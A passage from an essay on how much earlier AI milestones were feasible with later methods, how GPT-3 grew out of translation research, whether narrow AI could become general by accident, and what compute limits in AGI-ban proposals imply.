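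Not every problem has such a long delay. The obvious way to add two numbers is already close to the best possible, so no later method would have helped early computers much. Ho and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, in which 30% to 43% had improved faster than hardware on moderately large problems, while many others had stagnated. People tend to rerun problems whose methods they know have improved, so the delays found in reruns are probably longer than the delay for a typical milestone.

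### Chess on a 1994 desktop

IBM's Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 30 processors and 480 chips designed for chess. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, better software would have made the supercomputer unnecessary. The test behind this claim used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs.

The tester simulated old computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine per move, since a slower computer examines fewer in the same time. The tester then measured how well Stockfish played at each speed in about 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older programs, and used benchmarks of old processors to match each speed to a year.

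The chess engine Stockfish had an Elo rating (the usual measure of chess strength) of about 3,400 on a modern desktop. It still reached about 3,000 at the speed of a typical 1997 desktop, and about 2,850, Kasparov's level, at the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, which came out in 1994. A desktop computer running Stockfish could therefore have played as well as the world champion three years before Deep Blue beat him.

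The three-year figure understates the delay because it comes from comparing a cheap desktop with an expensive supercomputer. When the tester compared programs on similar hardware, Stockfish's lead was at most slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. This fits with Deep Fritz, running on a PC, beating world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006, 12 years after the 486 came out.

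IBM's project used far more hardware than the PC program, which let it beat a world chess champion nine years earlier. That gap roughly resembles the extra delay from relying on ordinary product improvement instead of a deliberate project, although the companies that sold chess programs also wanted to beat champions.

The simulation may overstate the delay. It gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486, and the tester estimates that this overstates the delay by up to a year. The simulated machines may also have been too fast, because old processors examined only about half as many positions as expected from their speed ratings. The tester estimates that this overstates the delay by about 18 months.

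A more serious problem is that developing a program takes much more computing than running it. Stockfish's developers tested their changes in millions of games on modern computers, which a team in 1994 couldn't have done. So even though a 486 could have run the finished program, a team with 486s may not have been able to develop it.

Stockfish's lead also shrank on the slowest machines, since a very slow computer can't do much with any method. The strongest modern chess programs use neural networks, which were even less suited to old hardware. Leela Chess Zero, a neural network program, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000, so today's best method would not have been the best in 1994.

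### Handwritten digits from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. It was one of the first practical uses of the training method behind nearly all of today's AI. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and then used later techniques to improve it without making it bigger.

The original network misread 5.0% of its test images. Those images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank images from a newer collection to the same size, and the rebuilt network misread 4.1% of them. He then added the modern techniques one at a time, so each row of the table includes the changes above it.

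| Method | Training images | Errors on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 method, rebuilt | 7,291 | 82 |
| Modern way of scoring mistakes in training | 7,291 | 87 |
| Modern way of adjusting the network (AdamW) | 7,291 | 72 |
| Training images shifted slightly at random | 7,291 | 43 |
| Parts of the network switched off at random (dropout), and simpler artificial neurons | 7,291 | 32 |
| 1989 method with more data | 50,000 | 54 |
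| All the changes with more data | 50,000 | 24 |

The new techniques cut the errors by about 60%. Training would have taken about 12 days on the 1989 workstation instead of 3, but the finished network would have read digits just as fast. Dropout dates from 2012 and Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, from 2014, so dropout and AdamW both came more than twenty years after a computer could have run them.

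Other people may have reached the lower error rate by other means long before 2012, so it was not necessarily twenty years late. To measure the delay, somebody would have to find the first program that made so few errors on comparable images.

The 1989 method made a third fewer errors when trained on seven times as many images. People could have collected and labelled those images in 1989, so the lack of data was partly due to cost. Better methods helped more than better data in this case, although Wissner-Gross suggested that data was the limiting factor in six famous AI advances.

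After these changes, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. Several other modern techniques help mainly in much larger networks, and he concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

### From a saving in compute to a number of years

Few milestones have had a rerun, but researchers have measured algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a method needs to reach a given performance, more widely. If a later method needs only 1/k of the compute, and the price of compute halves every h years, the same budget would have been enough earlier by

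years = h · log₂ k

If the later method needs 1/100 of the compute and the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, the same budget would have been enough about 17 years earlier (2.5 × log₂ 100 ≈ 17).

The answer depends heavily on the assumed halving time. If computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, as *From AGI to ASI* estimates, the price of computing halves every 1.7 years and the answer falls to 11 years. In the chess test, a factor of 100 to 1,000 equalled only about ten years of hardware progress, because desktop computers were improving even faster.

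The formula also covers only the price of compute. According to a study that Ho and colleagues cite, programmers in 2019 could match AlexNet, the best image recogniser of 2012, with 1/44 of the training compute. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, AlexNet's budget would have bought that much in about 1998. But AlexNet learned from a huge collection of labelled photographs that became available only around 2010. Once we include the data, AlexNet came about two years after it became feasible, instead of 14.

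For language models, Ho and colleagues collected results from 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. They fitted an equation in which a model's performance depends on its size, the amount of text it learned from and its date. In simplified form, the equation says that training with C operations is worth

C · 2^(t/0.7)

operations with the methods of t years earlier. In other words, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 0.7 years, or 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

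More recent estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many tests of ability into one scale, and finds faster progress when limited to the most efficient models of their time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess for all kinds of training, including improvements in data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes an estimate based on the falling price of running models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) did their own rerun, training small models with various combinations of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and comparing how much compute each needed.

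| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, all models | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient models | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Patel and Han | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.65 |

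The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of two- to sixfold a year, but takes this figure from a 2024 study, so it isn't separate evidence. Epoch AI warns that most of the estimates rest on sparse data and doubtful assumptions. One assumption is that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that this alone could make the measured rate up to nine times too high.

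### Why new methods help less on small machines

The estimated saving for language models from 2012 to 2023 is a factor of 22,000. That is 14.4 halvings, or 36 years at 2.5 years each. So with the methods of 2023, the budget that trained a language model in 2012 should already have been enough in 1976. This is hard to believe, and in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found a likely reason, which is that much of the saving seems to exist only at large scale.

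They first took a small modern language model and replaced its newer components with older ones to see how much more compute it then needed. Most of the newer components each cut compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together saved only a factor of 7.9 because they overlapped. Adding published estimates for improvements the team didn't test, such as better data, brought the total to a factor of about 76.

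They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that was common before 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with the performance they required. It needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest standard, but 1/29 to reach a higher one. When they extended this trend to about 10^22 operations, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, and added the other improvements, the total reduction in compute was 3,360-fold, much closer to the 22,000-fold reduction they were trying to explain.

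The number of years therefore depends on the size of the system that first reached the milestone:

| Saving from later methods | Applies to | Years earlier, if prices halve every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | Models trained with about 10^15 operations | 16 |
| 3,360 | Models trained with about 10^22 operations | 29 |
| 22,000 | Every size, if the saving doesn't depend on scale | 36 |

For comparison, a modern AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. Old projects used little compute, so the first row is the most relevant to old milestones. Human-level AI will presumably take an enormous training run, so later methods could make it look far more overdue than the small language models of 2012 do.

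The estimate for large models is uncertain. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with fewer than 10^17 operations and extended the trend to 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that the LSTM might have done better with more careful tuning. But the claim that new methods help small models much less depends mainly on experiments they ran at small scale.

Patel and Han's results support that claim. At compute budgets of up to 10^19 operations, the methods and data of 2025 together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 15 compared with those of 2019. By the formula, that saving is worth about ten years. If the saving had grown 2.7-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues' estimate implies, it would have been a factor of nearly 400.

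Patel and Han also found that better data had saved more than three times as much compute as better models. This further limits how early that saving could have been made, because the datasets of 2025 were mostly careful selections from a vast collection of web pages. Somebody could have made a similar selection in 2019, when most of the pages were already online, but not in 1996, when most of them hadn't been written yet.

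The reruns could also make old computers look less capable than they were. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that rapid growth in computing may have led researchers to methods that work best at large scale. If computers had stopped improving in 1996, researchers would have had a strong reason to look for methods that suited the machines they had. Nobody knows how good those methods would have been, since hardly anyone looked for them.

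Even if a method would have worked on old computers, researchers using them might have missed its value. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose advantage grows with scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment, or even inferior to the method it would replace. A team with a small computer could have invented the transformer, compared it with an LSTM, and reasonably decided it wasn't worth pursuing. A limit on computing could therefore slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use.

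### AI models that know only old text

The reruns measure only hindsight feasibility, because the programmer already knows the later method. One way to investigate contemporary feasibility is to give an AI model only the knowledge available at a certain date and see whether it makes the next discovery.

In early 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested testing whether an AI system that had learned everything known before 1911 could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, 2026). *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends tests of this kind and mentions a recent attempt, Machina Mirabilis.

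This test doesn't work on an ordinary language model, because the answer is already in its training data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured this effect by asking a modern model which of two rival theories reinterpreted the evidence in three real episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names, but only 48% of the time when the experimenters disguised them, which is no better than guessing. Even then, it always got Einstein's special relativity right, apparently because it recognised the formula.

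Some researchers have therefore trained models only on old text. In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented a model trained on English text published before 1931. They proposed testing whether it could come up with later inventions, such as Sikorsky's helicopter of 1935, Alan Turing's theoretical computer of 1936 or the photocopying process that Chester Carlson patented in 1942, but reported no results for these tests.

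They did test whether talkie, whose training text predates digital computers, could learn to program. Given a few examples, it solved some very simple problems. For instance, when shown a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples.

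Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a similar model, TypewriterLM, on text from 1700 to 1913. They measured how probable the model rated descriptions of 2,344 historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913 than to those of earlier events, whereas a modern model assigned about the same probabilities to both. Levine and colleagues found a similar drop for talkie after 1930. These tests show that the models mostly lack later knowledge, but they don't show whether the models could discover anything.

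Talkie still learned about some later developments, including Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably because some documents had the wrong date or a modern introduction. A few such facts hardly matter in conversation, but a single page about general relativity could invalidate Hassabis's test.

The models are also weak. TypewriterLM answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 51% for a version of GPT-2 from 2019 and 77% for a small modern model. This is partly due to errors in scans of old books. Levine and colleagues found that text from standard scanning software was 30% as useful for training as text that people had typed out. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

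If a model this weak fails to discover relativity, we learn almost nothing about what was possible in 1913, because physicists then were much better at physics than the model. Success would be far more informative, provided no later text had leaked into the training data, because it would show that the knowledge of the time was enough to make the discovery.

The same test could be applied to AI itself. Luo and colleagues mention several families of models, built mainly for financial forecasting, with a new cutoff date for every year between 2000 and 2024. Researchers could ask the models with cutoffs from 2010 to 2016 how to improve machine translation, and count how often each proposed something like the transformer, which was published in 2017. If the 2012 model proposed it about as often as the 2016 model, the idea was probably within reach several years before anyone published it.

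The experimenters would also have to count the wrong proposals. They know the transformer worked, so they could pick it out of 10,000 suggestions, but a team in 2012 would have had to build and test the suggestions to find it. If the transformer appeared only once among thousands of equally plausible ideas, that might have taken years.

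## What the rise of language models shows

The transformer began as an attempt to improve machine translation. Less than ten years later, AI systems built on it write software, answer medical questions and prove theorems. This is the closest known case of general ability growing out of work on a narrow task, but it only partly fits, because the people who did most to scale up the transformer wanted general AI.

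### From translating text to predicting it

Older translation programs worked through a sentence one word at a time, so each step depended on the one before. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which compares all the words of a sentence with each other at once, so the work can be split across many chips. After three and a half days of training on eight chips, a transformer translated English into German better than any earlier system.

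The eight inventors of the transformer, nearly all of them at Google, had the narrow goal of making translation programs train faster by splitting the work between chips. Besides translation, they tested it only on working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. They planned to try images, audio and video next, but they didn't mention general intelligence. Splitting the work between chips later made enormous models practical.

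OpenAI used the transformer in 2018 for its first GPT model, which learned to predict the next word and then needed extra training for each task. GPT-2, released a year later, did tasks without the extra training. By then OpenAI's researchers were openly aiming for general systems. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) called existing systems "narrow experts" and wrote that they wanted to move towards systems that could do many tasks.

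Radford and colleagues had reason to think that predicting text would teach a model other skills. GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. Some of these pages contain a French phrase followed by its English translation, and a model that can translate will predict the English half better. They called this speculation, and their results partly supported it. On a reading test, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four earlier systems without using the 127,000 training questions that came with the test. On a test of factual knowledge, it answered only 4% of the questions correctly.

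GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave it 10 to 100 worked examples of a task in its input, followed by a new case to solve.

| Test | GPT-3, shown a few examples | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the last word of a passage | 86% | 68% |
| Trivia questions | 71% | 68% |
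| Factual questions typed into Google | 30% | 45% |
| Choose the right ending for a description | 79% | 86% |
| Choose the right ending for a short story | 88% | 92% |

GPT-3 scored lower than more specialised systems on three of these five tests. A firm that needed only one of these skills would often have done better with a specialised system, so in 2020 a general model was not yet the obvious way to make a narrow product. But it had the commercial advantage of not needing the thousands of labelled examples that specialised systems typically required for each new task, which were expensive to collect.

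GPT-3's ability to learn from examples was partly unplanned. OpenAI trained the model only to predict text, and nobody designed it to pick up new tasks. But Alec Radford had already seen the ability in earlier language models, and Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 partly to test whether the ability would grow with model size.

### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) explains how learning to predict text could produce such broad abilities. A model first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words go together. Much later it learns to keep track of whether a character in a story is still alive, and that ice cream in a freezer won't melt. Mistakes about such things are rare, so correcting them hardly changes the average error. Always using the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle, instead of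 guessing, would reduce a model's error by less than 0.02 bits per character, when its total error was still one or two bits per character.

Improvements this small would look like a poor investment to a firm selling a phone keyboard with word suggestions. This may be a real example of a step that no customer would pay for. In the waiting-time model, such steps cause the longest waits.

The average error itself falls very predictably. Gwern gives the formula that OpenAI fitted:

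L = 2.57 · C^(−0.048)

Here L is the error in predicting the next piece of text, and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit of about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, which gives an error of 1.73. A thousand times more compute would reduce it to 1.24. A team that knows this formula can work out how far a given budget will lower the error. Levin and Maas list this kind of predictability as one sign that a field is ready for a huge project. However, Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of error.

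Some abilities seem to appear suddenly. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full version, with 175 billion, got about 80%. Wei and colleagues (2022) collected many such jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps come from the scoring. If an answer has n parts and the model gets each part right with probability p, the chance that the whole answer is right is

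pⁿ

If a task has ten independent parts and an answer counts only when all ten are right, raising a model's chance of getting each part right from 50% to 80% raises its score only from 0.1% to 11%, but raising that chance further to 98% brings the score to 82%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for its sums, its scores rose smoothly with model size.

They are probably right about many of the jumps, but customers don't pay for partly correct sums. A researcher who tracks partial credit might see an ability coming years ahead, while a firm that tracks only its sales could see its product go from useless to very useful in a single version. If human-level AI came by accident, the people who built it might therefore get little warning.

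### Google and OpenAI

Google had invented the transformer and had more computers than OpenAI. In late 2019 it trained a language model called T5 with about a tenth of the compute that GPT-3 would use. Gwern argues that Google went no further because Google Brain, one of its main AI laboratories, preferred work that it could soon put into products. In mid-2020, three years after the transformer, Google presented GShard, a model with 600 billion parameters that used only a small part of them at a time. This narrow work had produced a much better translator, which translated 100 languages into English.

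DeepMind, another Google laboratory, complicates the comparison because it wanted general AI as much as OpenAI did. According to Gwern, DeepMind expected to have to find the right algorithm for each of the brain's abilities, one at a time. OpenAI had less money and fewer people, so it bet that a simple method would be enough if the model was large. To build GPT-3 first, OpenAI therefore needed this unpopular belief as well as the aim of general AI.

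Gwern is an outsider who favoured scaling and inferred what the laboratories believed from their research and public statements. There is also some evidence that others would soon have built a model similar to GPT-3. The largest language models grew from 0.1 billion parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020, and Google, Nvidia and Microsoft all built large ones. But five months after GPT-3 came out, nobody else had announced a standard model with more than 17 billion parameters.

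DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model larger than GPT-3, by the end of 2020, though it didn't announce it for another year. Gwern had expected rivals to hold back until it was too late. By then, DeepMind knew from OpenAI's work that the approach worked. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is about halfway to finding it. Without OpenAI, Google's laboratories would also have had to discover that the approach worked.

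### How much earlier GPT-3 was affordable

Gwern estimates that the compute for GPT-3 cost about $5 million. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, a budget of B million dollars would have paid for the same training run earlier by

years = log(B / 5) / log(1.5)

| Budget | Earliest date, judging by price alone |
|---|---|
| $5 million | May 2020 |
| $10 million | September 2018 |
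| $15 million | September 2017 |
| $50 million | September 2014 |

The $50 million run would have happened almost three years before the transformer existed. Gwern thinks older kinds of network would probably have worked too, with more compute. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the older LSTM needed up to 29 times as much compute as a transformer even in small models. That would raise GPT-3's cost from $5 million to at least $145 million, more than anyone was spending on one AI model.

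Budgets of $10 million to $15 million are more plausible. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published in 2018, estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and that each run used up only a small part of the hardware's value. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in 2017, used about half as much compute as GPT-3. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft in 2019, used about two-thirds as much as GPT-3, according to a comment on the forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*.

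DeepMind could have done less with language than these game programs suggest. Much of their compute went into playing practice games, which separate machines can do independently, but the chips that train a large language model have to exchange results constantly. Google didn't publish its main tools for splitting very large models across chips until late 2018.

Data was probably not an obstacle. Most of GPT-3's training text came from web pages collected between 2016 and 2019, and it was trained on less than half of what remained after filtering. Pages collected by the end of 2017 might therefore have been enough, if somebody had filtered them equally well.

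A rich company could have trained a model of GPT-3's scale roughly one to two and a half years before OpenAI did. The longer figure assumes a budget of $15 million and a team that could split up the model without Google's tools. The shorter one assumes the team waited for those tools and then trained the model for a few months. Both leave out failed runs and preliminary experiments, which could have multiplied the cost.

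This is hindsight feasibility, because in 2017 nobody had good evidence that a giant language model would be worth $15 million. GPT-2 provided some in February 2019, and OpenAI published its scaling formula in January 2020. By contemporary feasibility, GPT-3 was therefore at most about 15 months late, and OpenAI spent some of that time building it. This short gap is evidence of how fast a deliberate project can be, but it is little help in estimating how long an accidental discovery would take.

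### Fields that stayed narrow

Katja Grace's 2014 example of narrow AI becoming general was a self-driving car that keeps improving until it can buy a boat. Google started its self-driving car project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. According to a November 2026 *Fortune* report, Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. Over 17 years of product development, the cars have become much better at driving but still do nothing else.

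Driving software might have had a reason to become more general. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after several cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A person would have understood what the police wanted. The rare situations that driving software has yet to master often call for this kind of general knowledge, which fits Grace's argument.

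But Waymo has been getting that knowledge from general models that other people built. In 2024 its researchers presented EMMA, an experimental driving model based on Google's Gemini, which handles text and images. EMMA could take in only a few camera images at a time, couldn't use the cars' laser sensors, and needed a lot of computing. In December 2025 Waymo wrote that its driving system included a part trained with Gemini to interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle. There seems to be no public example of a driving system that was developed into a general model or supplied the core of one.

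Gwern doubted that general models would help much with self-driving cars. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a follow-up from May 2022, predicted no major progress in self-driving over the next two years, because cars couldn't run such large models and needed extreme reliability, and carmakers were cautious and had a lot of existing hardware. Progress has been faster than that, though general models may not be the main reason.

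Computer chess is another field that stayed narrow. The strongest programs still only play chess, even though some now use transformers. DeepMind did broaden its game programs, from Go alone to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and then to Atari video games as well. It did so as part of a deliberate search for general AI, rather than to meet demand from people who buy chess programs.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is one of the most successful narrow systems. It earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its 2020 version used attention, the central idea of the transformer. A later version also handles DNA and drug molecules, but AlphaFold has not expanded beyond such closely related tasks.

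The most likely reason that language work led to general ability, while these other fields didn't, is that its data is broader. People write about nearly everything, so predicting all kinds of text takes some knowledge of nearly everything, whereas a database of protein structures covers only proteins. If this is right, one narrow task with broad enough data might be enough to lead to human-level AI by accident, so its arrival doesn't depend on how many narrow fields there are or how good they get. Translation, speech recognition and web search all work with such data.

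### How deliberate effort grew

The number of projects aimed at general AI hardly changed in the years when OpenAI was developing its GPT models. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) found 72 active projects in 37 countries. An earlier survey had found 45 projects in 2017, but Fitzgerald and colleagues searched more widely and raised the 2017 count to 70. By 2020, 13 of those 70 had ended and 15 new ones had started.

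A count like this gives a tiny start-up the same weight as OpenAI. The largest projects had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest. The four largest were OpenAI, DeepMind and two Swiss-based academic projects that studied the brain.

Spending grew much faster than the number of projects. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. That rate amounts to about a 33-fold increase over four years. These figures include models built for purposes other than general AI, so they are only a rough guide to the effort going into it.

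The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought in the largest companies. Gwern had predicted a few months earlier that they would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. In later notes, Gwern called this the follow-up's most important wrong prediction and said that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular ChatGPT would be. Google responded to ChatGPT by merging Google Brain with DeepMind and assigning the new laboratory to build a competitor.

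So even the people selling general AI didn't know how much customers wanted it until they had a product. This is a problem for the view that demand would have pulled narrow firms towards general AI, because firms can't respond to demand they don't know about. It also suggests that once an accidental product showed what was possible, money would follow within months.

In June 2026, *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, described AGI as "a concrete next-decade target for many of the largest AI organizations". Almost every narrow field can also now borrow from general models, so the years since ChatGPT can't show how far narrow AI would have gone alone.

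### Where AI stands in late 2026

The evaluation group METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. This was about one hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and the new ones have answers that a computer can check, so they suit AI better than much office work does.

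In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that some AI model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly changed versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

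People disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived, partly because they are looking at different ends of this range. A model that can do more than three days of a programmer's work, or settle a famous mathematical problem, looks superhuman. But the same model may be unreliable on one easy question in seven, which would be a concern for anyone who wanted to leave it in charge of an office. *From AGI to ASI* treats human-level AI as still to come, although it lists several major mathematical results that AI produced in 2026. That view is the more accurate one if "nearly every cognitive task" includes doing the easy ones dependably, but at the pace METR reports, it may not stay accurate for long.

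### How long translation alone might have taken

Research on narrow AI produced the transformer, which people deliberately pursuing general AI then turned into GPT-3. Google's translation models from the same years give a rough idea of how long it would have taken to get from the transformer to GPT-3 if nobody had been aiming at general AI.

OpenAI estimated that Google's translation system of 2016 took 79 petaflop/s-days to train, or about 7 × 10^21 operations. The method used for AlphaStar gives about 2.4 × 10^22 operations for GShard, Google's translation model of mid-2020. The compute Google used to train its largest translation models therefore grew only about 1.4-fold a year. Training GPT-3 took 13 times as much compute as training GShard.

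The table shows how long Google's models would have taken to reach GPT-3's level at several growth rates. The 3.6-fold rate assumes that spending grows as fast as Cottier and colleagues found and that hardware gets 1.5 times cheaper each year. The 1.5-fold rate assumes the same hardware trend but flat budgets.

| Starting point | Yearly growth in compute | Reaches GPT-3's level | Delay after GPT-3 |
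|---|---|---|---|
| T5, late 2019 | 3.6-fold | Mid-2021 | 1 year |
| GShard, mid-2020 | 3.6-fold | Mid-2022 | 2 years |
| GShard, mid-2020 | 1.5-fold | Late 2026 | 6 years |
| GShard, mid-2020 | 1.4-fold | Early 2028 | 8 years |

Without a deliberate project, a model trained with GPT-3's compute might have come one to eight years later than it did. The fast rows probably understate the delay, because OpenAI and its rivals caused much of the growth in spending, while the slow rows probably overstate it, because they ignore better methods. If methods also improved 2.7-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, the six-year delay would shrink to about two years. The 1.4-fold rate depends on only two models, and OpenAI's estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or three. If the 2016 figure is three times too high, the delay in the last row falls from eight years to four.

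Compute alone would not have been enough either. GShard learned from pairs of translated sentences, and nobody had a reason to test whether it could write a computer program. Somebody would have had to train a model of that size on ordinary text and then notice what else it could do. Translation teams at least had a reason to do the training, because ordinary text could make translations more fluent. Google had already used up to two trillion words of it for that purpose by 2007.

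GPT-3 was also far from human-level AI. Companies that wanted general AI then taught its successors to follow instructions, work through long problems and use other software. If firms building only narrow AI had been slower at each of these stages, the delays would have added up, unless those firms had decided to pursue general AI after seeing the first general model.

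## What proposals to ban general AI but allow narrow AI imply about the gap

Several groups want governments to ban companies from building human-level AI but let them keep developing narrow AI. Such a ban would end deliberate attempts to build human-level AI, which could then arise only by accident from work on narrow AI. Anyone who expects the ban to work for decades therefore assumes that narrow AI would not become general for at least that long.

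General language models already exist, and most of these proposals would let people keep using them. Reaching human-level AI by accident would therefore take less further progress than it would in a world with only narrow AI.

### Three proposals

*Keep the Future Human* (March 2025 version), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. It proposes banning any system with all three and allowing most others. It accepts AlphaGo, which is intelligent but narrow. It also accepts bots that bid in auctions, which act on their own but do little else, and "oracles", which can answer questions on any subject but take no action.

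Aguirre relies mainly on liability to prevent AGI. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he proposes that anyone who builds a system with all three properties should be liable for the harm it does, even if nobody can prove they were at fault, and that executives should in some cases face criminal charges. He also proposes limiting the compute that goes into any AI output to 10^27 operations, mainly to prevent superintelligence, since he thinks the limit would have to be quite low to prevent AGI.

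*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. David Wood (2024), on the blog dw2, lists its main measures. Governments would prohibit AI that can break out of its environment or improve other AI at machine speed. They would also require licences for training, computing and applications, to limit how general AI systems become.

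The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would prohibit training any AI with more than 10^24 operations, about three times what GPT-3 took. Developers would need approval for anything above 10^22, which would have included Google's 2020 translation model. Self-driving cars and medical technology could get exemptions from both limits. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same numbers.

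Scher and colleagues write that the treaty must be "strong enough to prevent ASI from being made accidentally", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Each country would also set up a secure way for researchers to report forbidden discoveries they had made by accident.

### How much time supporters hope to gain

The treaty would have no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might need to last for decades. They say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* backs a halt until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe and the public supports it. Aguirre names no period but expects limits on compute to become harder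 to maintain over the next decade.

These are goals, not estimates of how long narrow AI would take to become general. Scher and colleagues do estimate that the United States would gain about six months by stopping alone, and perhaps a couple of years if it and China stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere. But those figures measure how far behind the next deliberate project is, not how soon someone might build general AI by accident.

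MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone can supply the missing date. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an If Anyone Builds It page accompanying a book by two of them, notes that the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the US government about atomic weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first would be ready in six years. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

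### The arithmetic of a compute limit

A fixed limit on training compute loses force as methods improve. Suppose human-level AI needs M times as much compute as the limit allows, and the need falls by a factor of f each year. It then becomes feasible under the limit after

T = ln M / ln f

years. If M is 1,000 and the need falls threefold a year, T is 6.9 / 1.1, or about 6.3 years. If the need falls only 1.5-fold a year, T is about 17 years.

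The factor of 1,000 is illustrative. It happens to be the ratio between Aguirre's limit and MIRI's, although Aguirre also counts the compute used to run a system. If human-level AI took 10^27 operations, Aguirre's limit would not delay it, while MIRI's would delay its feasibility by 6.3 years at the threefold rate.

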